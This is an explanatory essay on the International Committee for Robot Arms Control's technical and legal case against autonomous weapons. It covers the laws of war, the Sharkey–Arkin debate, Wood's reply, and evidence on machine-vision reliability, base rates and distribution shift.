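# ICRAC's technical case against autonomous targeting: unpredictability, brittleness and the replies

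## What ICRAC claims and which laws it appeals to

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of academics and technologists that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated. Like many opponents of these weapons, ICRAC objects on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person. It also argues on technical grounds that machine perception is limited, that an enemy can fool it, that opposing systems will interact in ways nobody can forecast, and that no testing programme can reproduce the conditions of war. It concludes that commanders cannot count on these weapons to comply with international humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war.

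Four people founded ICRAC in 2009: Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield; Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in New York; and Rob Sparrow, a bioethicist. New Scientist reported the founding that September. Sharkey was chair when the group first took its case to the United Nations. According to ICRAC's list of officers, Asaro is now chair, Altmann and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, are among the vice-chairs, and Laura Nolan, a software engineer in Ireland, is IT secretary. Sharkey, Altmann, Asaro, Suchman and Nolan are the group's main voices on technical questions. ICRAC (2014) described its members as mainly academics, in fields from robotics and physics to psychology and international law.

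ICRAC is easily confused with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate humanitarian organisation founded in 1863 that acts as a guardian of the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would strictly limit the rest. ICRAC initially called for a complete ban, but in a May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General it endorsed the ICRC's two-tier approach by name.

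### The legal rules

ICRAC's legal premises come mostly from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts its core rules on targeting as customary law.

The first rule is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do. A gunner may therefore fire on a soldier burying a mine but not on a farmer digging a ditch, although the two look much alike from a kilometre up. Article 41 also protects anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which covers people who are in enemy hands, clearly express an intention to surrender,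 or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A tank crewman who climbs out with his hands up gains this protection, even if he was a lawful target a few seconds earlier.

Proportionality, also in Article 51, applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An enemy supply lorry parked beside a crowded market is a military objective, but destroying it there would probably be unlawful. If the vehicle were a mobile headquarters directing an offensive, the attack might be lawful despite the same risk to the crowd.

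Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For example, if a crew has clearance to bomb a bridge and a bus drives onto it, someone has to notice the bus and reassess the attack.

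The terms "feasible", "expected" and "excessive" require reasonable conduct, not perfection, and ICRAC's critics use this in their arguments. ICRAC's own paraphrases of the law can also be loose. Its *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) describes proportionality as a ban on attacks in which expected civilian losses "exceed" the advantage sought. This wording suggests that the two can be measured on one scale, which ICRAC denies.

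The same memorandum makes a more interesting argument about precautions. Commanders must use all the information available to them, and a weapon full of sensors supplies much of it. A commander who launches such a weapon and then ignores what it transmits is treating it as a dumb bomb. On this view, better technology increases the duty of human control because it makes more control feasible. The argument is good where the data link holds but weaker where the enemy has jammed it, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

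The objection to unpredictability also has a legal basis. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. In an August 2026 working paper commenting on a draft UN text, the ICRC (2026) said that a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, together with requirements of predictability and reliability, puts that prohibition into practice.

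### The documents, 2009 to 2025

The founders' 2009 proposals resemble ordinary arms control. In its mission statement, ICRAC called for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous systems, keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles and banning robot weapons in space. It also held that machines should not decide to kill people.

ICRAC's *The Scientists' Call* (2012) focuses on computing. The group released the one-page text, dated November 2012, with its signatures on 16 October 2013. According to the press release, ICRAC's *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013), 272 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Alan Bundy, who works on automated reasoning at Edinburgh; and James Hendler, a former chief scientist in the information systems office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Call covers technical matters only briefly.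 The signatories doubt that robots have three functions that lawful targeting needs: accurate target identification, situational awareness, and decisions about proportionate force. They also ask how devices running complex algorithms will behave when they meet, and warn that such encounters could start or escalate a conflict.

In May 2014 states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon. Altmann's opening statement referred to the weapons' "inherent unpredictability". Two days later the philosopher Heather Roff argued on ICRAC's behalf that the behaviour of autonomous systems is by definition probabilistic and therefore unpredictable, so no commander can have effective control over them (ICRAC, 2014).

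Roff's conclusion doesn't follow from this alone, because reliability and predictability are different. Reliability is how rarely a system fails, and predictability is how well one can say beforehand what it will do in a particular circumstance. Artillery shells scatter at random, but gunners use them lawfully because they know the size of the scatter. ICRAC therefore needs the further premise that nobody knows how an autonomous weapon's errors are distributed in war. Roff supplied something close to it in a separate statement on operations, in which ICRAC (2014) said that nobody can properly field test large-scale combat across several domains.

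ICRAC gave delegates to the 2015 meeting a leaflet, *LAWS* (2015), listing ten problems that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) pose for global security. Most are political, including proliferation, a lower threshold for war, and use by police and armed groups. Two concern the machines themselves. The first is that when a mobile device meets a hostile one running unknown software, the result is "scientifically impossible to predict". The second is that coding errors, jamming, spoofing and supply-chain attacks make the weapons "inherently insecure". The list does not include target recognition, the first concern in the Call.

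The 2017 memorandum restates the technical argument in new terms. It says AI systems run on "brittle software", meaning software that works well in familiar conditions and fails sharply in slightly different ones. It accepts that plentiful data might make self-driving cars work, because traffic is comparatively structured and regulated, but argues that a battlefield is chaotic, the enemy is trying to defeat the system, and the data will be noisy at best. The memorandum also claims that AI techniques have "not improved much since the 1980s" and that progress is spreading sideways rather than upwards, which has aged badly. The group's confidence about the foreseeable future rested partly on that claim, although its contrast between roads and battlefields does not depend on it.

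By 2025 much of ICRAC's case was about methods that learn from data, although Sharkey had told delegates on its behalf in April 2018 that the computing method behind a weapon's autonomy did not matter for defining it. ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (11 April 2025) starts with the labels in training data. To build a targeting model, developers must sort people, buildings and patterns of activity into categories such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group, and the boundaries of those categories are often vague. A model can reproduce such labels very accurately and still pick out people whom the law protects. Better sensors would help with the 2013 worry that machines could not perceive their surroundings well enough, but they would not help when developers have not settled what the machine should look for.

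A month later Asaro delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) in New York. ICRAC argues that models become outdated because current data is hard to obtain in contested areas. Developers must then update them, and because each substantial update may break something that worked before, they must also repeat verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that the specification fits its real use). The tools for doing this with AI systems "do not yet exist, if they are possible at all". Generative models also hallucinate, producing false output that is hard to tell from true output, and ICRAC holds that their architecture guarantees this. The hallucination argument applies to generative AI, which ICRAC expects to enter the wider systems around a weapon, but not to every image classifier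 in a missile's seeker.

Both 2025 texts also cover software that produces lists of targets faster than people can check them. Strictly speaking, these are decision-support systems, in which software proposes targets and a person formally decides. ICRAC includes them because it thinks the person's decision means little at that speed. Including them is reasonable, but evidence about target lists does not necessarily apply to weapons that fire on their own.

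ICRAC also softened its demand. In 2014 it wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on ethics, also of 13 May 2025, it accepted that regulated systems might target military vehicles and installations automatically under human supervision. It kept its prohibition on targeting people and civilian objects this way, including civilian objects that an enemy puts to military use. ICRAC therefore has less to prove on technical grounds, since it no longer needs to show that a machine cannot recognise a tank.

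ICRAC seems to have issued nothing of its own in 2026. The newest statements on its home page in August 2026 were from May 2025.

### The claims

Put together, the documents contain four claims about machines:

1. Perception: in battlefield conditions a machine cannot reliably tell a lawful target from a protected person or object.
2. Deception: an enemy who wants the machine to err can make it err, by spoofing, jamming or tampering.
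3. Interaction: when opposing systems meet, neither side can foresee what they will do.
4. Testing: no trial before deployment can cover the situations that a war will produce.

A fifth claim is that the law's own concepts call for judgement that a computer cannot carry out at all. In the ethics statement, Asaro described proportionality as weighing the value of a target against the value of lives, homes and surroundings. On this view, these values are not numerical by nature, so a programmer who assigns them numbers does so arbitrarily, and one who lets an algorithm learn them from a dataset has given up responsibility for them.

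Technical progress affects these claims differently. The claim about perception concerns engineering, so each new generation of systems tests it again. The claim about interaction rests on secrecy between enemies, which better engineering does not remove. In a statement published by ICRAC (2015), Altmann pointed out that the designers on each side will do their utmost to hide how their systems work. The claim about judgement denies that performance is the right measure, so no level of performance could refute it.

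### Who has to prove what

The Call's signatories argue that lawful force requires certain functions, and that there is an "absence of clear scientific evidence" that robots have them or are likely to have them in the foreseeable future. They therefore "question whether" robots could meet the legal requirements, without proving that they cannot, and ask for a prohibition.

Arguing from doubt to prohibition requires a rule about who bears the burden of proof. ICRAC's rule is that whoever wants to field the weapon must first show that it can comply with the law, which its speakers in Geneva have more than once called precaution. The Protocol gives this some support. Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and Article 57 makes the attacker responsible for verifying targets. But those duties apply to each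 weapon separately, so a navy that had thoroughly tested an anti-ship system for use in open water could argue that it had met them. Missing evidence also seems a better reason for a moratorium, which can end when the evidence arrives, than for a permanent ban. Sharkey's answer, in the group's statement of August 2018, was that states that invest heavily in the meantime, on the strength of what he called "hopeware", will find it hard to turn back when the humanitarian crises begin.

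ICRAC sometimes goes further than saying there is no evidence that autonomous weapons could comply with the law. In its closing statement of April 2015, the group said its members' peer-reviewed research had shown that such weapons could not comply for the foreseeable future, and the 2017 memorandum contains a similar forecast about telling combatants from civilians. In August 2018 Sharkey returned to the weaker claim that there was "absolutely no evidence" that future machines would comply. A sceptic can answer that claim only by producing evidence of compliance, but the stronger claim is a prediction that ICRAC has to defend.

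Some individuals go further than the text that 272 people signed. In a personal comment attached to the 2013 press release, Bundy said that autonomous weapons "will violate the Geneva Convention" because they cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. Most of the detailed arguments are in work that members publish under their own names, such as Sharkey's 2012 paper on distinction. In April 2018 ICRAC's site reposted an essay from Suchman's blog about an AI primer that the UN's disarmament research institute had written for delegates. The primer opened by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that had mastered the board game Go, as a sign of rapid progress. Suchman pointed to the conditions that the primer itself attached to such successes (a clear goal, a constrained environment, interactions that a computer can simulate) and read them as cautions about military use.

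The CCW decides by consensus among its 128 states parties. At its Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates instead gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted this outcome.

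## Arguments from principle: can the law's judgements be computed?

*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) gives the fullest statement of ICRAC's doubts about distinction and proportionality, and much of the later debate is in some way a reply to it. It uses the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives onto it if it isn't. The Harpy therefore discriminates in a weak sense, but it cannot tell a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school, and the legality of the strike may depend on that difference.

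### Sharkey's three missing components

Sharkey argued that robots lack three of the main things that distinction requires. One is adequate sensing. Cameras, sonar and infrared sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much else. Some laboratory systems could recognise faces in still images, but Sharkey doubted that they would be much use against moving people or from the air. He pointed out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

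The law also lacks a definition of a civilian that could be programmed into a computer. A computer can carry out any procedure that somebody can write in a programming language, but the programmer has to specify every element. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition of a civilian to common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines civilians negatively, as people who are not combatants.

The last is common sense, or what Sharkey called battlefield awareness. Even if engineers solved the sensing problem and a robot could reliably tell a uniform from civilian clothes, it would still be unable to work out what people were doing and why. Sharkey allowed that machines might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. He suspected that discrimination at a human level "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no feasible amount of computing would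 achieve it. He offered no proof, and he acknowledged in a footnote that a surprise was possible. He concluded firmly only that nobody could yet rely on a machine to apply the principle as well as a soldier.

### Does machine learning supply the definition?

Sharkey's point about definitions assumes that someone has to write the rule for identifying a civilian, which machine learning does not require. Developers collect thousands of images, label each one, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its output matches the labels. Software recognises faces this way, although no programmer can fully define a face. If software could learn to recognise civilians in the same way, the missing definition would not matter.

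In its April 2025 submission, ICRAC answered that somebody still has to sort the people in the training data into categories, and that the categories are vague. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign ICRAC co-founded, holds that no stable and universal profile of a combatant exists. The vagueness is worst where fighters wear no uniform. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) points out that developers must then build target profiles from assumptions about hostile behaviour. A system that looks for temporary command posts might mistake a peaceful gathering for one if its training data did not reflect local religious customs.

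Sometimes an image does not contain the fact that settles a person's status. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, reissued in March 2026, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and becomes a lawful target while he does so. More training images would not help a system distinguish the two cases, because both thieves look the same.

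Sharkey's point therefore still holds after the change of method, but it applies to fewer cases. It is a strong objection to software that looks for insurgents but a weak one to software that looks for tanks, whose labels nobody disputes. A soldier watching the thief would not know his motive either, but might question him or remember something from the day before, which is the common sense that Sharkey had listed separately.

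### The easy and the hard proportionality problem

Sharkey divided proportionality into two problems. The easy one is to limit the damage of an attack by choosing the right munition and aiming it well. Software can help with this, and the US military already had a program for it called bugsplat. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. Sharkey imagined a strike near a school with 200 children, where good software might select a munition that killed fifty of them instead of all of them. Someone would still have to judge whether the target was worth fifty children's deaths, and whether those deaths would turn the local population against the attackers and so damage the military aim. Sharkey called that decision qualitative and subjective, and reserved it for commanders who can be held responsible for it.

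Mark Gubrud, who had presented the first version of ICRAC's Berlin Statement in 2010, questioned whether this was beyond a computer. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that ICRAC published but did not endorse, Gubrud (2012) observed that human commanders have little objective basis for calling harm excessive. They have some examples and judicial precedents, which a programmer could put in a database, and they know that somebody may review the decision later. Gubrud asked whether a machine might satisfy the principle of proportionality if reviewers found its decisions reasonable as consistently as human ones. The database would contain few precedents, since courts have seldom ruled on proportionality in battle.

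His other suggestion, that the machine need not make the judgement, is harder to dismiss. A commander who knows the weapon's limits can weigh the likely harm before launching it and accept some risk of a mistake, as commanders do when they send soldiers. Gubrud still wanted a ban, on the principle that machines should not decide to kill, but he thought that technical limits alone were grounds for regulation and slow deployment.

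ICRAC has answered this kind of argument on moral more than technical grounds. In a statement to the UN expert group, it said that only a moral agent understands the value of a life, and that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

### Arkin's reply: compare robots with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research had US Army funding, applies a different standard. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he judges robots by whether they could comply with the law better than human soldiers do, and he considers the human record dismal. Soldiers take revenge for lost comrades, misread unclear orders and come under pressure to produce a high body count, and some enjoy the power of killing.

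Arkin gives six reasons for thinking that robots might do better:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first.
- Its sensors, such as radar that works through walls, may come to penetrate the fog of war better than human eyes.
- Designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud judgement.
- Robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
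- Computers can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- A robot working beside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence might discourage them.

Arkin argues that if robots did outperform soldiers, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He considers such performance attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and expects it in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, where a robot could manage without a person's full moral faculties. The unsolved problems he lists include telling targets apart on the battlefield and recognising people who are *hors de combat*. He supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, but thought an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable.

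Holding fire when unsure is the most attractive of these advantages, but it only works if the software's confidence drops when it is about to make a mistake, and a program may mistake a rake for a rifle with high confidence. The advantage also doesn't require autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone has no one aboard to protect and its operator can hold fire too. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting, records the argument that remotely operated weapons could deliver many of the supposed benefits under direct human control, though this again depends on the data link.

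### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor, software that sits between the program proposing an action and the weapon that would carry it out. It checks each proposed use of lethal force against rules that programmers have derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that would break them. The laboratory tested the prototype in simulation. Arkin described the work as "baby-steps" and said it was far from anything an army could field.

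Sharkey objected that the governor relies entirely on information from systems "to be developed" by others. It has no sensors and cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. A rule against shooting the wounded has no effect until another program identifies someone as wounded. In a simulation the experimenters can supply that fact, so a successful trial shows only that software can apply a rule once it has the facts. That is evidence against the view that legal rules as such cannot be written in code, but Sharkey's objection was mostly about how the system would get the facts.

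He also objected to the vocabulary. Arkin's design includes a variable named guilt, a single number that rises with each perceived violation. Once it passes a fixed maximum, the set of lethal actions open to the robot becomes empty:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

Sharkey compared this to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a set temperature, and noted that the machine relies on people to report the violations. He borrowed the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. He suggested the more neutral name "weapons disabler" for the mechanism, which might still be a sensible safety device.

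### The 2014 debate

Sharkey and Arkin both gave papers at the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva in late March 2014, before officials from 21 states, and then debated each other at the UN. According to *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (Siegel, 2014), the debate opened the four-day CCW meeting on 13 May. Siegel could not find a video of it, so the March papers are the best guide to where the two men disagreed.

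Arkin's paper in the ICRC report shortened his 2013 article. Sharkey's was more specific than his earlier one. He said automatic target recognition worked only on military objects in uncluttered places, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea. He expected it to improve in the longer term, but said methods for determining whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline". He accepted that fixed defensive systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles might be tolerable under constant human supervision.

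He also ranked human control in five levels, from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that attacks unaided. He rejected the unaided program and the level just above it, at which a person has only a limited time to veto the machine's choice. He answered Arkin's comparison with soldiers by arguing that people's failure at a task does not show that a machine would do better, because they may have been asked to work in a way that does not suit human psychology.

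Neither Sharkey nor Arkin thought that the machines of 2014 could reliably tell civilians from fighters in a real battle. Sharkey wanted a guarantee that the machines would comply with the law, which he said nobody could give for the foreseeable future. Arkin wanted them to do better than soldiers, and objected to a ban before research had shown whether that was possible. The ICRC's summary of the March meeting matched Sharkey's view of the technology, stating that software able to make the law's qualitative judgements was impossible at the time and unlikely in the foreseeable future. It also recorded the argument that autonomous weapons could comply when doing simple tasks in predictable places.

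### How well do soldiers distinguish?

Arkin's comparison needs evidence about soldiers as well as machines. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, both at the University of Copenhagen, complained that nobody had compared the two systematically. They proposed that researchers list the tasks required to comply with each legal principle, assess people and machines on each task, and estimate how much either could improve.

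The evidence they collected about human performance is not reassuring. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties and for 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that US forces lost. Noise, heat, stress and lack of sleep degrade performance. Gunners who expect to see the enemy are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In experiments, people who held a gun were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand.

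In one of their cases, from Afghanistan, American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where Americans had been attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the farmers for men, because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one of them and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

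Trabucco and Heller think that machines will eventually do better than soldiers in at least some situations, because machines do not tire or fear death. They concede that machine judgement still lags behind and call their own analysis impressionistic. They are too quick to claim that a machine will not mistake a vehicle for a military one merely because it expects to find the enemy. A trained classifier gets expectations from its training images, and one trained mainly on pictures of armed men might have done no better with the sickles. Its error would also be repeated in every copy of the software, unlike a tired soldier's. Still, their evidence makes it hard to argue for a ban from machine error alone, because that argument depends on soldiers reliably complying with the law.

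### Weapons or attacks?

Sharkey and Arkin both ask whether a machine can distinguish. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that it doesn't have to, because distinction governs attacks and therefore the people who carry them out. A rifle cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, but no one thinks that makes rifles unlawful. For Wood, the test is whether a commander uses a weapon in a place where its weaknesses are acceptable. On this reading, the Harpy's inability to recognise a school is a reason not to launch it over a town with radars on its roofs, but no objection to launching it against a fleet at sea.

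Wood also thinks that critics demand too much perception. The Protocol protects soldiers who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so an attacker need not infer unexpressed intentions. Soldiers too badly wounded to fight are protected if the attacker should recognise their condition, which depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. A pilot strafing a trench has less information than the infantry inside it, and the legal standard for the pilot reflects that. Wood argues that armies would gain no excuse by buying worse cameras, since poor sensors simply narrow the places where a weapon may be used. Against fighters without uniforms, a cautious program would hold fire until someone used a weapon. It would miss the lookout and the man directing mortars by mobile phone, which would put the army at some disadvantage but break no law.

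Wood's most contentious example is an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city, usually with between five and ten civilians inside. He stipulates that the target would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons moderately well would kill the soldiers and between three and five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may, and in fact must, use the drone, because the law requires the less harmful means. One could object that the bomb kills the civilians incidentally, while the drone selects and shoots them. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone. In his view, the attacker is the person who sent the drone, and that person directed it at the headquarters.

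The example works because the commander knows the drone's errors in advance. With three to five expected deaths, the comparison is easy. A commander who had no idea how many people the drone would mistake for soldiers could not make the comparison, and ICRAC expects real commanders to be in that position.

The ICRC's position paper also conflicts with the legal step. According to the ICRC, each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore make sure beforehand that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. On that view, a user who activates the drone expecting it to shoot a cleaner has launched an attack on a civilian. Wood and the ICRC also disagree about nearly the same case. Wood thinks it may be lawful to release an anti-tank weapon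 among construction vehicles that it could mistake for tanks, if the military need is great enough. The ICRC calls it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

Surrender is another point of conflict. The ICRC notes that some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to negotiate, and that a soldier putting down a rifle may look, to a sensor, like one about to shoulder it. The flag is ambiguous to human soldiers too, but the similar movements are more of a problem for machines, and experiments can measure that problem. The ICRC would ban autonomous attacks on people and restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, away from civilians. Most of Wood's examples of weapons already in use would be allowed under that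 rule, so the practical disagreement is mainly about attacks on people and attacks near civilians.

The ICRC adds that some weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any use. Opaque systems may be among them, because using a weapon whose output one cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps learning after activation and about swarms with emergent behaviour. Wood accepts that AI makes weapons harder to predict, but concludes only that a system must be predictable enough for the particular mission and that a less predictable one will have fewer lawful uses.

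The meaning of "explain" matters here, because a commander might know from thorough trials that a weapon picks the wrong target once in a thousand times without knowing why. Under Wood's standard, the commander could use it wherever that error rate was tolerable. The ICRC wants users to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors and algorithms, just as someone dropping a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can block the laser. An error rate doesn't give users that information, and it holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

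## Experiments on machine recognition, and what testing can prove

Sharkey gave time frames for his doubts about machine vision, so they can be checked against later results. In 2012, he forecast that machines could take up to fifty years to manage even limited discrimination. In his 2014 paper for the ICRC meeting, he wrote that armed forces did not use automatic target recognition in cluttered scenes, because it was unreliable there, and that he expected little change in the near to medium term.

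The 2012 forecast is hard to score because Sharkey did not say what would count as limited discrimination. If telling a tank from a lorry is enough, machines met that standard within three years. Sparrow, another of ICRAC's founders, wrote in 2015 that distinguishing a tank from civilian cars and trucks was "well within the capacity of existing systems", though he still thought that picking out insurgents in a city might be beyond robots for many years.

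The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology can do today, given the rapid progress of machine intelligence. That is a fair objection to any permanent ban that rests on poor machine recognition alone, but it leaves open how well machines recognize objects now and how anyone would find out.

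### Uniforms and surrender

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* claims that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier can, and that they can reliably recognise someone laying down arms and raising their hands. His legal argument would still hold if both claims were false, since he would then allow such weapons in fewer places. But the claims make the argument look much more practical, and they have little support.

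For uniforms he cites two works. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016) is a policy brief on how weapons already use autonomy and how future ones would differ. In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), Winter does say that machines may now surpass people at observation and recognition. Winter's references include medical studies of cancer images and several web pages from Patriot One, a company that sells a detector for concealed weapons. A program that finds tumours on a scan may still fail to recognise a muddy jacket seen from a drone. Winter also concluded that using autonomous weapons with current technology would be unlawful, because distinction requires judgement as well as perception.

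The evidence on surrender comes from South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the demilitarized zone. Wood is more careful in his footnote than in his text, writing only that people *claim* such systems can recognise surrender. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), one of the two articles he cites, reported that the gun could spot people up to two miles away in daylight, issue a spoken warning and recognise motions such as dropping a weapon and raising the hands. The article gave no trial results, so there is no way to tell how often the gun missed a surrender.

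Velez-Green also wrote that robotic sensors could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. The engineers therefore programmed the SGR-A1 to treat everyone in the zone as an enemy, which they could do because no civilians live there. This makes the gun decent evidence for restricting where a weapon operates, but weak evidence that a weapon can recognise who somebody is. The manufacturer denied that the gun could fire without a person's approval.

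### A 2026 test of reliability

Better measurements exist for general-purpose AI models, which were not built to find targets but show how far machine vision has come. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and must say how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers, who work at Google, ran each question six times.

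The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or sixteen times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 when all sixteen answers had to be correct.

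About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16 per cent of the failed cases, which would be a problem for a system looking for soldiers under trees. Letting a model reason for longer helped little on vision tasks. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision.

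Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores probably understate performance on ordinary pictures. On the original question in each group, a single human volunteer was right 90.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best models did across the whole test. Someone who shares Arkin's view that machines need only beat soldiers could take some comfort from that. But across the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, which was the models' weakest area.

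People also outperformed models on two smaller benchmarks from the same month. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can assemble local cues into a whole picture. It gave three models and two human participants the same 60 items, and the people scored 67 per cent while the models scored between 18 and 30. Two people is a tiny sample, and the only OpenAI model among the three, GPT-5.5, was several versions behind the best in Kelly's test. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers seven kinds of visual task that people find easy, and also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

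The pattern of the errors matters more to ICRAC's case than their number. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any errors, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic. This is brittleness, and a developer who had tested only the three easy variants would have had no warning of it. The models' own doubts would not have been much of a guide either. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Arkin's hope that a robot will hold fire when unsure depends on these percentages being high.

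### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

A high accuracy score can also mislead because it leaves out how many fighters there are to find. Suppose a drone watches a town of 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters, and its classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 fighters and 1 per cent of the 990 civilians, which is also 9.9 people, so half of those it marks as fighters will be civilians.

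With only one fighter in the town, about ten of every eleven people flagged would be civilians. In a trench system with 900 soldiers and 100 civilians, the same software would flag 891 soldiers and one civilian. To reduce the civilian share of those flagged in the first town to about 9 per cent, the developer would have to cut the error rate tenfold, to one in a thousand for each group.

The arithmetic applies to human lookouts too, so it is not an argument against machines in particular. But it explains why Wood and the ICRC both care so much about where a weapon operates, and why a commander can learn little about how a weapon would perform in a town from a laboratory test in which half the pictures may contain a soldier.

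### New conditions and deliberate tricks

The example assumed that the 99 per cent would hold in the town. Machine-learning systems often lose accuracy when the data they meet differs from the data they learned from, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Even a slight shift can reduce accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures than on the old. The models that did best on the old set generally did best on the new one, so the old scores were still useful for choosing between models, but they underestimated the error rate on new pictures.

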